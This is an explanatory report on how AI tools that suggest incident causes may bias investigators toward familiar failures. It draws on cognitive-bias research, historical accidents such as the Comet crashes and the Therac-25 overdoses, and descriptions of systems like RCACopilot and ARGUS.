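# AI-assisted root cause analysis and the risk of anchoring on familiar failures

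## What root cause analysis is and where AI suggestions enter it

Root cause analysis is the work of finding out why something went wrong, in enough depth to keep it from happening again. Software companies do it after outages, airlines after accidents and hospitals after errors that harm patients. Doctors do much the same work when they diagnose the disease behind a patient's complaints. In this report, the incident is the unwanted event and the investigator is whoever has to explain it, such as an on-call engineer, an accident investigator or a clinician. Many investigators now start from a list of suspected causes written by an AI system. The worry is that the list steers them towards causes that were common in the past.

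### Five steps and one slow application

An investigation has five steps: collect evidence, list possible causes, test them, repair the fault, and record what happened. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, treats listing and testing causes as ordinary experimental science. The engineer proposes a cause, then either checks whether the system's state fits it or makes a controlled change and observes the result. The order of the steps can change. In a major outage, Google wants its engineers to restore service before they explain the failure.

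The same chapter describes a customer whose web application suddenly slowed down, with response times up nearly tenfold and processor use almost quadrupled. The engineers first considered two common causes, heavier traffic and a recent configuration change. They ruled out both because traffic had jumped only briefly and the slowdown began on a Saturday, when nobody was changing anything. Then a developer noticed that it coincided with a rise in one type of database call, which is often a sign of a missing index. The guess was reasonable but wrong, since images had also slowed down and they never came from that database.

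With a launch a week away, the engineers moved the application to more powerful machines and kept looking. They eventually found an old bug in the application's access control, which created and stored a new object whenever anyone opened a particular path. An automated security scanner had recently scanned the application and created thousands of these objects in half an hour. The application then checked all of them on every request.

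### The dispute over the single root cause

The slow responses were the symptom, what people noticed. The bug was the root cause, the fault that set off the incident. The security scan was a contributing factor because it made an otherwise harmless bug cause harm, though the scan itself had no fault.

That sorting is debatable, because the bug had been there for a long time without hurting anybody, and the scan would not have harmed an application without the bug. Many safety researchers think that most serious incidents are like this, and that looking for one root cause is therefore a mistake. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a blog post on engineering failures, makes this objection. It criticizes the "Five Whys", the technique of asking "why?" until the answers run out, which assumes that each symptom has one sufficient cause and so treats past events as a single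 chain.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that the name itself does harm in hospitals, because it implies a single cause and leads investigators to simple linear accounts. They describe a cataract operation in which the patient received the wrong lens. The investigators blamed the presence of two lenses in the operating room and a failed double-check, and the hospital responded with training, a poster and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, a different surgeon in the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens. One repeat doesn't prove that a broader analysis would have prevented it, but other evidence from medicine also suggests that errors have many causes. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* traced 93 of the 100 diagnostic errors it studied to 548 separate factors, about six per case.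 According to *Root Cause Analysis*, a patient-safety guide from a US health agency, some prefer the term "systems analysis".

The term "root cause" is still in use, and it does little harm as long as people understand that a failure can have more than one. The singular matters more when software produces a ranked list of causes, because a ranking can lead the reader to pick only one.

### What a hypothesis generator does

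A hypothesis generator is an AI system that takes the evidence of an incident and proposes one or more suspected causes. Its natural place is the second step. In IT operations the usual output, according to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on language models that read system logs, is a ranked list of candidates, each with supporting evidence such as log excerpts. Researchers commonly grade such lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the true cause is among the first k suggestions. (That measure fits best where there is one true cause to find.)

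Microsoft's *Deep Investigation*, which documents a feature of its Azure SRE Agent, gives the example of an application that is using too much memory. The agent gathers metrics and deployment history and proposes three causes: a memory setting too large for the space available, a leak in recently changed code, or growth in a neighbouring process. It confirms the first because the setting is 4 GB and only 4.5 GB is available. It rules out the second because nobody has deployed new code for a week, and leaves the third open for lack of data. The example is the vendor's own and is suspiciously neat, but the design does address the worry about narrowing. The agent forms two to four theories and keeps the rejected ones visible, so that the first plausible answer doesn't end the search.

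Tools like this already cover the first three steps, and sometimes the fourth. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its agent weighs competing hypotheses against supporting and contrary evidence, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent also looks for patterns in past incidents to recommend improvements. Jain (2026), in *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*, reports that Microsoft's internal use of such tools has reached more than 1,300 agents and 35,000 mitigated incidents.

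In *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs*, Malyi, Shek and Biscaya (2025) gave a language model 92 maintenance entries from a single, unusually troublesome wind turbine. It proposed twelve causal chains, each with a confidence level. In one of the more convincing chains, technicians had replaced a rotation monitor, then a circuit board that reads the generator's speed sensor, and finally the sensor itself. The model's hypothesis was that the whole measuring chain had been degrading, rather than three parts failing separately. Malyi and colleagues find this plausible and present all such output as a starting point for experts to check.

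The medical equivalent is diagnostic decision support, software that suggests possible diagnoses to a clinician. A nurse whose patient has a fever and falling blood pressure might see sepsis near the top of the screen. *Evaluation of User Interface and Workflow Design*, a paper on a bedside system for nurses, reports that its designers wanted the system to estimate the likely diagnoses from the current findings and to prompt clinicians to check every possible outcome, especially the severe ones. They hoped this would make clinicians less likely to fix on one idea. People who build these tools often expect this benefit, while critics fear the tools will have the opposite effect.

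AI can also be used after an incident is over. Jin, Bei and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures*, had a language model apply the Five Whys to a bank's past incidents, where teams had often recorded symptoms instead of causes. Over 70% of the problems the bank had attributed to outside factors, such as management or vendors, turned out to come from its own code or missing automation, and later reviews confirmed the system's findings in 95% of cases. Here AI widened the search, or at least directed it somewhere more useful. However, the system's last component checks each cause against recurring patterns in past incidents, which an unprecedented failure would not match.

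In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the second step by itself. They made 988 cases by removing the conclusions from finished expert documents, then asked 15 language models for lists of hypotheses. In the IT cases, three models ranked above the hypotheses drawn from the experts' own documents, but in safety investigations only one did. Another language model compared the lists on qualities such as grounding, breadth and usefulness to rank them, so a list could do well on all of these and still lack the real cause.

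### Anchoring, automation bias and premature closure

Anchoring means staying too close to the first value or explanation one was given. The classic demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune, then asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. The number influenced their estimates even though they had watched the wheel produce it, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

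In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product, and nobody gave them an anchor. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards too little. An investigator working without software also has anchors of this kind, such as their own first hunch, so an AI suggestion may replace a bad anchor as easily as add one.

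The idea of anchoring also applies to a suspected cause, if one thinks of the probability an investigator gives that cause. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines anchoring in medicine as leaving the final probability too close to the starting one. Its example is patients whom doctors send home from the low-urgency part of an emergency department but would have admitted from the high-urgency part.

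Automation bias occurs only when a machine is involved. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the bias into two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. Premature closure occurs when an investigator finds one plausible cause and stops considering reasonable alternatives.

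Suppose an AI tool suggests that a memory leak caused an outage, but the real cause is an expired security certificate. An investigator who sees the certificate warning but gives it too little weight is anchoring. One who restarts the servers because of the tool's suggestion, without checking the logs, commits an error of commission. If nobody checks the certificates because the tool didn't list them as a possible cause, that is an error of omission. An investigator who notices high memory use, records a leak as the cause and closes the ticket commits premature closure, which can also happen without an AI tool.

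These errors tend to occur together. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, anchoring occurred alongside premature closure and delay in reaching the correct diagnosis.

### Why the common cause should come first

It is still reasonable to begin with the familiar explanation, because ignoring a cause's base rate is also a mistake. The base rate is how often the cause occurs among all incidents, before considering the evidence from this one. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants short personality sketches of people from a group of engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that the group was 70% engineers and others that it was 30%. By the rules of probability, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times higher for participants told 70%, but both sets of participants gave essentially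 the same answers.

Google tells its engineers to test causes in decreasing order of likelihood, allowing for the risk of each test. The wind turbine data show what this can save. Among 1,065 maintenance records for one electrical subsystem, the language model counted 15 types of failure, and the top eight made up around 80% of events. Checking those eight first would settle most cases. (Several of these types describe what tripped, not why, so they are base rates of recorded labels more than of causes.)

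The correct way to update the starting odds is Bayes' rule, which multiplies them by how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If one cause accounts for 40% of past incidents and another for 1%, the odds start at 40 to 1. A log entry that is ten times likelier under the rare cause lowers them to 4 to 1, so the common cause is still the better bet. A second, independent finding of the same strength makes the rare cause the favourite, at 5 to 2. It is reasonable to start with the common cause, but an investigator who still favours it after the second finding is making a mistake.

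Base rates from one system can be misleading in another. Google notes, for example, that a slowdown is unlikely to come from a single dead disk if the storage system was designed to survive one. Also, a cause that has never occurred has a recorded frequency of zero, and if that is used as its probability, no evidence can raise it. Anyone who reasons from past records therefore has to set aside some probability for causes that aren't in them.

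### Which failures are new

A failure can be new in three senses. It may be new to an organisation but common elsewhere. It may be absent from the records or data the tool draws on, which is what "new failure" means from here on. Or it may be unknown to anyone.

A failure can be new to the people investigating it but common in a model's training data, or the reverse. A small company's first database deadlock is new to its engineers, but deadlocks are well covered in the public text used to train language models. Two technicians may know a 30-year-old pump's quirk by heart, though it may not appear in any data. Some incidents are new only as combinations of familiar elements. The access-control bug surprised the owners of Google's slow application, but the engineers already knew the pattern of applications slowing down as their stored data grows.

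The question is whether investigators find new failures later, or less often, with the tool than without it. A tool that leaves a new failure off its list has not necessarily done harm, because people without AI also misread unfamiliar accidents. A tool can also improve average performance while people miss more of the events it fails to flag. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with an automated aid handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for students without one. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 0.18.

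## How investigators without AI settle on familiar causes

Investigators settled on familiar causes long before software could suggest them. Nobody has a good estimate of how many new failures people miss without AI. Most of the evidence comes from famous cases, which are worth describing in detail because the wrong explanation was usually sensible.

### The Comet crashes

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to enter scheduled passenger service. On 10 January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba, about twenty minutes after leaving Rome, and all 35 people on board died. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets and set up a committee with the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, the body that wrote Britain's airworthiness requirements.

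According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the committee listed six possible causes: vibration of the control surfaces, structural failure in gusts, a fault in the flying controls, metal fatigue, a sudden loss of cabin pressure, and engine trouble, mainly fire. It thought fire was the most likely, which was a natural suspicion because witnesses on Elba had seen part of the aircraft fall into the sea in flames.

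Metal fatigue is cracking caused by repeated loads. The committee had good reasons to consider it mainly in the wings. Gusts load a wing many times on each flight, while cabin pressure rises and falls only once, and a prototype's wing had just developed cracks in testing. The cabin seemed to have passed its test. In 1953 de Havilland had put a section of it through 18,000 pressure cycles before it failed, at a time when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights.

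Some of the evidence already did not fit a fire well. The Italian pathologists who examined the bodies found injuries from explosive decompression and concluded that the burns had come after death. The engines did not reach the manufacturer's works until 21 March, and the engineers who took them apart found no failure that could have caused the break-up. By then, BOAC had modified its aircraft to guard against the suspected causes. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The government's Air Safety Board admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory cause, but it recommended no special restrictions, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March.

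Sixteen days later a second Comet crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. Both planes had left Rome, flown for about the same time and reached about the same height. Because of this resemblance, and because the modifications seemed to have ruled out many other causes, investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, looked again at the cabin. They put a Comet's whole cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. It split at the corner of a window after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real.

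The aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,290 flights and the one lost near Naples 900. These figures are consistent with the tank result, because the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress can differ by a factor of nine or more. An Italian fishing boat later brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof, where experts found signs of fatigue at the corner of a window.

Before the 1953 test, de Havilland had loaded the same section to twice its working pressure. That stretched the metal slightly at the most heavily stressed points, which lowered the stress there in later cycles and probably explains why the test came out so well. The court did not blame the company for trusting the result, given what engineers knew at the time.

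The committee considered fatigue and a burst cabin as well as fire, but it looked for fatigue in the wings and for weakness in the window panels. A longer list of causes would have helped much less than the test of a complete cabin, which nobody had thought necessary. The delay probably led to the 21 deaths near Naples, although salvage crews recovered no wreckage there and the court could only conclude that fatigue appeared to explain that crash too.

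### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced several of the previous model's hardware safety devices with software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of the American and Canadian regulators.

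The second overdose happened in July 1985 at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose. It stopped often, usually harmlessly, and operators normally responded by pressing the key to proceed. The operator did this after each stop until the treatment could not be resumed. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical treatment is about 200.

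AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected a momentary failure in one of three small switches that told the computer the position of the machine's turntable, which moves the equipment for each type of treatment into the beam. A single broken connection could leave the computer with an ambiguous position, and the engineers found weaknesses in the design when they simulated this. AECL's 1983 safety analysis also gave them a reason not to look at the software, because it had left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

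Nobody could make the switch fail, which was a reason to doubt that it was to blame. The tests were inconclusive, and AECL told the American regulator, the FDA, that it could not be firm about the cause. It redesigned the switch system anyway and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000.

That claim misled staff at another hospital, in Yakima, Washington, where a patient developed striped burns after treatment in December 1985. The staff considered the slotted trays used to shape the beam, then her chemotherapy. They also X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Because of AECL's figure, they did not believe the machine was at fault, and AECL wrote to say that the machine could not have caused the damage. The staff finally classified the injury as "cause unknown".

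In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose that killed him five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce this malfunction either and suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and on 11 April it gave a second patient a fatal overdose.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. She had typed the code for X-rays by mistake, then gone back and changed it to electrons. If an operator made this change within about eight seconds, part of the software never registered it and the machine prepared a mixture of the two treatments. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast to type.

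In January 1987, after AECL had found one software fault, a Therac-25 in Yakima gave another overdose because of a different one it had missed. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and on that pass the software skipped a check of the turntable's position. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose.

Leveson and Turner think the Hamilton overdose probably came from software too, since it resembled the later Yakima accident, but nobody has proved it. Four more patients received overdoses after Hamilton, and three of them died of the effects. An open-minded investigation might not have found the error right away, because the timing had to be so precise, but it could have kept AECL from telling hospitals that the problem was gone.

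Leveson and Turner also point out that investigators of any computer-controlled machine can always attribute a software error to a momentary hardware failure, because the computer reads sensors and acts through motors and switches, any of which might have malfunctioned. Without a log of what the software did, no test can rule this out. AECL could therefore keep its familiar explanation even though every attempt to confirm it had failed.

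### Cloudflare's outage

Cloudflare's network carries and protects traffic for a large number of websites. On 18 November 2025, many of those sites began returning errors, and Cloudflare's engineers suspected that an attacker was flooding the network with traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The engineers had good reasons to suspect an attack. The network kept recovering for a few minutes and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which another company's systems host, also went down. This was a coincidence, but it made some of the engineers think that somebody was attacking both. There had also been several very large attacks recently, known as Aisuru, and people in the internal chat room worried that this was another.

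The actual cause was a change Cloudflare had made to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. It made a query return duplicate rows, and those rows went into a file that Cloudflare's machines use to tell bots from people. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the software crashed when the new file exceeded its limit of 200. A new copy went out every five minutes, but at first only some parts of the database had received the change, so good files alternated with bad ones, which explains the puzzling recoveries.

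From the start, there was evidence against an attack. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from outside, reports that the errors were HTTP 500 responses, which indicate that a server failed to process a request rather than that the connection failed. This is only a hint, because an overloaded server can return the same error.

Cloudflare's engineers began investigating at 11:32. They spent the next hour and a half on errors in one of the company's storage services, trying to redirect traffic and limit accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. It was the company's worst outage since 2019. The attack theory could have prolonged it by at most about two hours. The delay may have been much shorter, but the published timeline doesn't separate time spent on that theory from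 time spent on other leads.

The true cause here was familiar, unlike the cracked cabin or the Therac-25's timing error. A recent change is one of the first things engineers look for after a failure, and Google's engineers had checked for one early on when their customer's application slowed down. A threat that was fresh in their minds drew Cloudflare's team away from that cause. What feels familiar to people depends on what they have seen lately as well as on what happens often, so a list of causes ranked by actual frequency might have served the team better than memory.

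### Counting premature closure

For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon tried to count such mistakes in 100 cases where internists had got a diagnosis wrong. They found the cases through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports, then read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 of the patients died.

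Faults in the system, such as poor communication, contributed to 65 of the cases, and faults in the doctor's thinking to 74. The researchers traced 93 cases to at least one of these, so 46 involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Lack of medical knowledge was uncommon, which suggests that most of these doctors could have thought of the right diagnosis had they kept looking.

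The researchers knew that every case had ended in error, which makes premature closure easy to see. Stopping at the first plausible diagnosis would have looked efficient if the diagnosis had been right.

### What investigation manuals look for

Familiar causes come from investigators' own experience and also from the manuals that many organisations give them. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight of these manuals. They looked at each manual's accident model (its assumptions about how factors combine to cause or prevent accidents), the factors it considered and how it organised the work of investigating.

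All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, which allow several contributing factors but still trace a path from causes to the accident. The factors were generally people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and his colleagues argue that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that these causes typically become specific problems to fix.

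IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, has published a similar criticism, which is that the models behind accident analysis are rarely explicit and that simple chains of cause and effect no longer suit plants whose parts are so closely linked. It could be hard to describe an accident as such a chain if every part worked as intended but the parts worked badly together.

The evidence is indirect, because Lundberg and his colleagues studied instructions and did not test whether investigators with different manuals would find different causes for the same accident. But AECL is a fairly clear example of the pattern. Its safety analysis left out programming errors, and its engineers did not find any until a hospital physicist showed them one.

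Reiman and Rollenhagen doubt that accidents will correct a bad model, because people often manage to explain an accident afterwards in a way that fits the model they already had. So an investigator who works without AI starts with assumptions from their training, their recent experience and perhaps a manual. An AI tool's list competes with all of these.

### The cases that leave no story

People retell the Comet and Therac-25 cases because the first explanation was wrong and patients or passengers died. Engineers rarely publish cases in which they suspected a bad update, reversed it and saw the service recover. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* has the same bias by design because it included only cases of error. These sources don't show how often the familiar cause is wrong, or whether investigators who stop early do worse than those who carry on.

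The figures for medicine are rough. Mull and Reilly, two physicians writing about a misdiagnosed patient, cite a study in which the admitting diagnosis was wrong in 6% of cases, and reports of error rates up to 12% in emergency departments. Estimates of major errors from a review of autopsies range from 8.4% to 24.4%. Even at the highest estimate, about three in four diagnoses have no major error.

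Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 patients arrive, the first diagnosis is wrong for 60 of them, and doctors stop looking after the first plausible diagnosis 70% of the time, whether or not it is right. They will stop early in 42 of the wrong cases and 658 of the right ones. A researcher who collects only the errors will find that the doctor stopped early in 70% of them, and may take this as evidence against stopping early without seeing that doctors did so just as often when they were right.

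If the doctors kept looking in all 700 of those cases, they would catch at most 42 errors, and at least 658 of the searches would find nothing. Whether the extra searching is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be and how easy the next test is. It would clearly have been worthwhile for the Comet, but not for a web page that loads slowly once a month.

However, when investigators wrongly settle on a familiar cause and nobody discovers the mistake, that leaves no story either. Investigators dropped their first explanation of the Comet crash after a second aircraft fell, and the Yakima staff reconsidered the striped burns only after another patient had similar ones a year later. If either failure had happened just once, the mistake might have gone unnoticed. Many failures never reach an investigator who could compare them. Leveson and Turner cite a finding by US government auditors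 that the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

An earlier Comet accident shows how hard it can be to tell whether a familiar cause is the right one. In May 1953 a Comet crashed in a violent storm near Calcutta, and an Indian court concluded that severe gusts or the pilot's handling had overstressed the aircraft. Nobody then suspected fatigue in the cabin. After the Elba crash, the Air Safety Board wondered whether the two accidents might share a cause, but the British court that established fatigue at Elba saw no sufficient reason to doubt that the storm had caused the earlier crash. The court may well have been right, but nobody can now check, and the case is still recorded as a familiar cause correctly identified.

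The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 6% or 12% where errors are hard to detect, and far lower than a collection of famous accidents would suggest. A fair test of an AI tool needs both ordinary and strange incidents, some people who work without the tool, and a cause established independently of both groups.

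## How AI tools produce a list of suspected causes

Past incidents are the obvious source of candidates for a tool that suggests causes. Some tools look up similar cases, some choose from a fixed list of faults, and medical programs match symptoms to diseases. The newest tools are agents, which query the failing system but often consult past incidents first.

### Looking up similar incidents

RCACopilot, which Microsoft developed for its email service, finds past incidents that resemble the new one and shows them to a language model. It is an early design that used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. But *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives both the formula for choosing the incidents and the instructions to the model, so readers can see exactly where past incidents enter the process.

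An investigation starts with an alert from a monitoring program. For each type of alert, engineers have written a "handler", a decision tree that gathers logs, error messages and measurements. One of the published handlers first checks the alert message against a database of known issues. If it finds a match, it skips the remaining diagnostic steps and goes to the suggested remedy, so it attributes some incidents to a known issue before the language model is involved.

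For the rest, the language model condenses the evidence to between 120 and 140 words. In one example, a mail server's test connections had failed twice with an unknown-host error, which looks like a fault in address lookup. But the handler had also counted the server's open network sockets, and a single process held 14,923 of the 15,276. The machine had run out of ports and could no longer look up addresses.

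A smaller model, which Microsoft trained on the service's own past incidents, then turns the evidence into a list of numbers, so that incidents with similar evidence lie close together. RCACopilot scores each past incident against the new one:

Similarity = 1 / (1 + distance) × e^(−0.3 × time gap)

The first factor is 1 when the two incidents look identical and falls as they become less similar. The second is 1 when they happen at the same time and shrinks quickly as the time between them grows. Chen and colleagues calculate that time from the incidents' dates but don't give a unit, so the examples below assume days.

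Suppose a near-perfect match, at a distance of 0.1, happened 30 days ago. Its score is 0.91 × e^(−9), or about 0.0001. A poor match from yesterday, at a distance of 2, scores 0.33 × e^(−0.3), or about 0.25, which is more than 2,000 times higher. A past incident's score halves every 2.3 days. If all the distances were below 1, differences in the evidence could change the score by a factor of two at most, so a 2.3-day difference in age would be enough to cancel them out. Measuring the time since each incident in weeks instead of days would make scores fall much more slowly, but the poor match would still score higher, at 0.32 compared with 0.25.

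The researchers discounted older incidents because most of the service's recurring incidents came back within 20 days, and some came back many times in a single week. They tried several decay rates and found that 0.3 worked best. But at that rate, an exact repeat after 20 days would score only 0.0025. The formula's bias toward recent incidents is much like that of Cloudflare's engineers, who suspected an attack partly because there had been several large ones recently.

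Frequency matters less than recency in RCACopilot, because it picks the five most similar incidents, each from a different category. A cause that has occurred 27 times gets at most one place, the same as one that has occurred twice. Without this rule, a run of identical failures last week could fill all five places. A common cause still has an advantage, because it is more likely to have a recent example.

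The language model receives the five past incidents as a multiple-choice question, with "Unseen incident" as the first option. It must choose either the past incident most likely to share the new one's cause or "Unseen incident", and explain its choice. The model can compare the description of each past incident with the new evidence, but "Unseen incident" has no description, so the model can only choose it by rejecting the others. Because the model must give just one answer, the engineer sees a single category instead of the five candidates.

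RCACopilot can also create a label for a cause it has not seen before. When a full disk crashed many processes, it labeled the cause "I/O Bottleneck", meaning that the system was struggling to read and write data. The engineers later recorded the cause as "DiskFull". Chen and colleagues consider the two labels close, and they are, but an engineer who took the first one literally might have checked the disk's speed before its free space.

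Meta described a different kind of lookup in 2024. Its tool searches code changes instead of past incidents. Simple rules, such as which team owns the code, reduce thousands of changes to a few hundred. A language model then looks at up to 20 changes at a time and picks five from each batch, and the tool repeats this until only five are left. (With 300 candidates, 15 batches would leave 75, four more would leave 20, and one more would leave five.)

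Meta trained this tool's model on about 5,000 examples from investigations whose cause was known, so past incidents influence its suggestions. When Meta tested the tool on past investigations, using only what people knew at the start, the true cause was among its five suggestions 42% of the time. A change that nobody has seen before can reach the top of the list, but an expired certificate or a failed cable cannot appear on it, because neither is a code change.

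### Choosing from a fixed list of faults

The limit is stricter in the classifiers that engineers use to diagnose machinery. These programs learn from labelled recordings, such as the vibrations of a bearing, and then assign one of the labels to each new recording. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) lists the ten labels in a widely used set of bearing data from Case Western Reserve University. One is for a healthy bearing, and the other nine are for damage to the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball, each in three sizes. A classifier trained on this data would still assign one of the ten labels to a bearing failing for another reason, such as a lack of grease.

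The classifier gives each label a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. These probabilities always add up to 100%, so none is left for a fault that is not on the list.

Softmax also uses only the differences between scores, not how high they are. If three labels score 4, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 96%. If they score −8, −12 and −12, the first still gets 96%, even though the recording fits none of them well. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Open-Set Recognition Methods for Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, warn that this kind of classifier tends to mistake unknown faults for known ones.

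How often a fault has occurred affects whether it has a label at all. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, point out that a plant's collected data usually lack some faults, especially rare ones. Frequency can also matter among labelled faults, because common ones may have more examples. Xu and colleagues gave every label 1,000 samples, so no fault had this advantage. A plant's own records would rarely be so even, and a classifier trained on them would normally lean towards the common faults.

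Researchers have tried to enable these classifiers to answer "unknown", usually by measuring how far a new recording lies from the known faults. Xu and colleagues call a recording unknown if it lies farther from the known groups than any of the training recordings did. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning* uses two rules. One rejects a recording as unknown if it is more than three standard deviations from the nearest known fault. The other rejects it unless the nearest known fault is less than 0.3 times as far away as the second nearest. A recording at distance 2 from one fault and 5 from the next has a ratio of 0.4, so the answer is "unknown".

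A strict cut-off labels unusual examples of known faults as unknown, while a loose one labels new faults as known ones. Li and colleagues point out that the same fault can also look different when a plant changes how it operates. In data from a simulated chemical plant, recordings of one fault formed two separate clusters. A single boundary around both would include the space between them, where a new fault might lie, so Li and colleagues draw a separate boundary around each cluster.

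### Matching symptoms to diseases

Early diagnostic programs in medicine also had fixed lists, but their designers had to decide explicitly how much a disease's frequency should count. In the early 1970s, Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds wrote a program that used Bayes' rule to choose among seven diagnoses for patients with acute abdominal pain. They used the records of past patients to find the base rate of each disease and the share of patients with that disease who had each symptom. A patient whose condition was not on the list would still have received probabilities for the seven diagnoses.

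Over the following decade, a team at the University of Pittsburgh developed INTERNIST-1, which covered several hundred diseases in internal medicine. For each pair of finding and disease, physicians rated how often patients with the disease have the finding and how strongly the finding suggests the disease. Fever, for example, is common in malaria but only weakly suggests it, because many other illnesses cause fever. The system accounted for how common a disease is through the physicians' judgement, mostly in the second rating, since a finding suggests a disease more strongly when that disease is common relative to others that cause the finding. A rare disease could still score well if the patient had a finding that hardly anything else causes.

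Current language models have no such table. They learn which diseases go with which symptoms from large amounts of text, so their answers reflect how often people write about a disease, which may differ a lot from how often patients have it. Textbooks and health websites repeat the common explanations, while published case reports favour strange ones, so the bias could go in either direction. A model's training text also cannot include an outbreak that began in the patient's town last week, although a doctor can mention it in the question. The two older programs let a doctor look up the number behind a ranking and correct it, which is much harder with a language model.

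When a language model has little information about an incident, it may give a vague answer. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on cloud incidents, describes a case in which file uploads had failed. Given only the incident report, the model attributed the failure to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers. The model's answer was broad enough to cover many past failures and gave an engineer almost nothing to check, but it scored well on automatic measures, which give higher scores to answers that share words with the correct one.

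### Agents that query live data

An agent addresses this lack of information by running queries. It is a language model that reads the results of each query and chooses the next, until it can propose a cause. Several large companies now use such agents routinely. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu et al., 2026) reports that Meta's agent of that name has supported several thousand incidents and starts several thousand further investigations a month in response to alerts. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an agent is the first responder when the company's system for testing and releasing software fails. These reports come from the companies themselves and don't show how common agents are elsewhere.

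*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single agent, though a smaller one. The agent, also called ARGUS, handles problems in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines and restarts them when they fail. When an alert appears in the engineers' chat channel, ARGUS investigates and posts a report underneath. It can read the state of the cluster but cannot change it. The paper also mentions OpenDerisk, a platform that makes more than 60,000 diagnostic runs a day.

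Before its first query, ARGUS adds background to the alert from three sources. It takes the three runbooks (written procedures for common alerts) whose keywords best match, up to three past incidents that score above 0.55 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and notes on particular subsystems. The researchers set the 0.55 threshold cautiously because Kubernetes alerts share so much vocabulary that unrelated ones look alike. The memory of past incidents also held only ten entries, so one misleading match could have done a lot of damage. If a source has nothing relevant, ARGUS adds a line to the prompt saying so, which is meant to discourage the model from inventing something.

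Runbooks are biased towards familiar failures because people write them for problems they have already had. *FixItFlow* (Walia, 2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 such guides, and presents a tool that writes new ones automatically from past incidents. The tool should help with failures that happened once and that nobody had time to document, but it cannot help with a failure that has never happened.

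ARGUS's language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then follows a fixed sequence of steps, including listing the symptoms and reviewing similar incidents, before it settles on a cause. It must cite a query result for every factual claim and write "Unknown" where it has none. A separate check rejects reports based on too little evidence. For a program that keeps crashing, for example, ARGUS must have looked at both the program's state and its logs.

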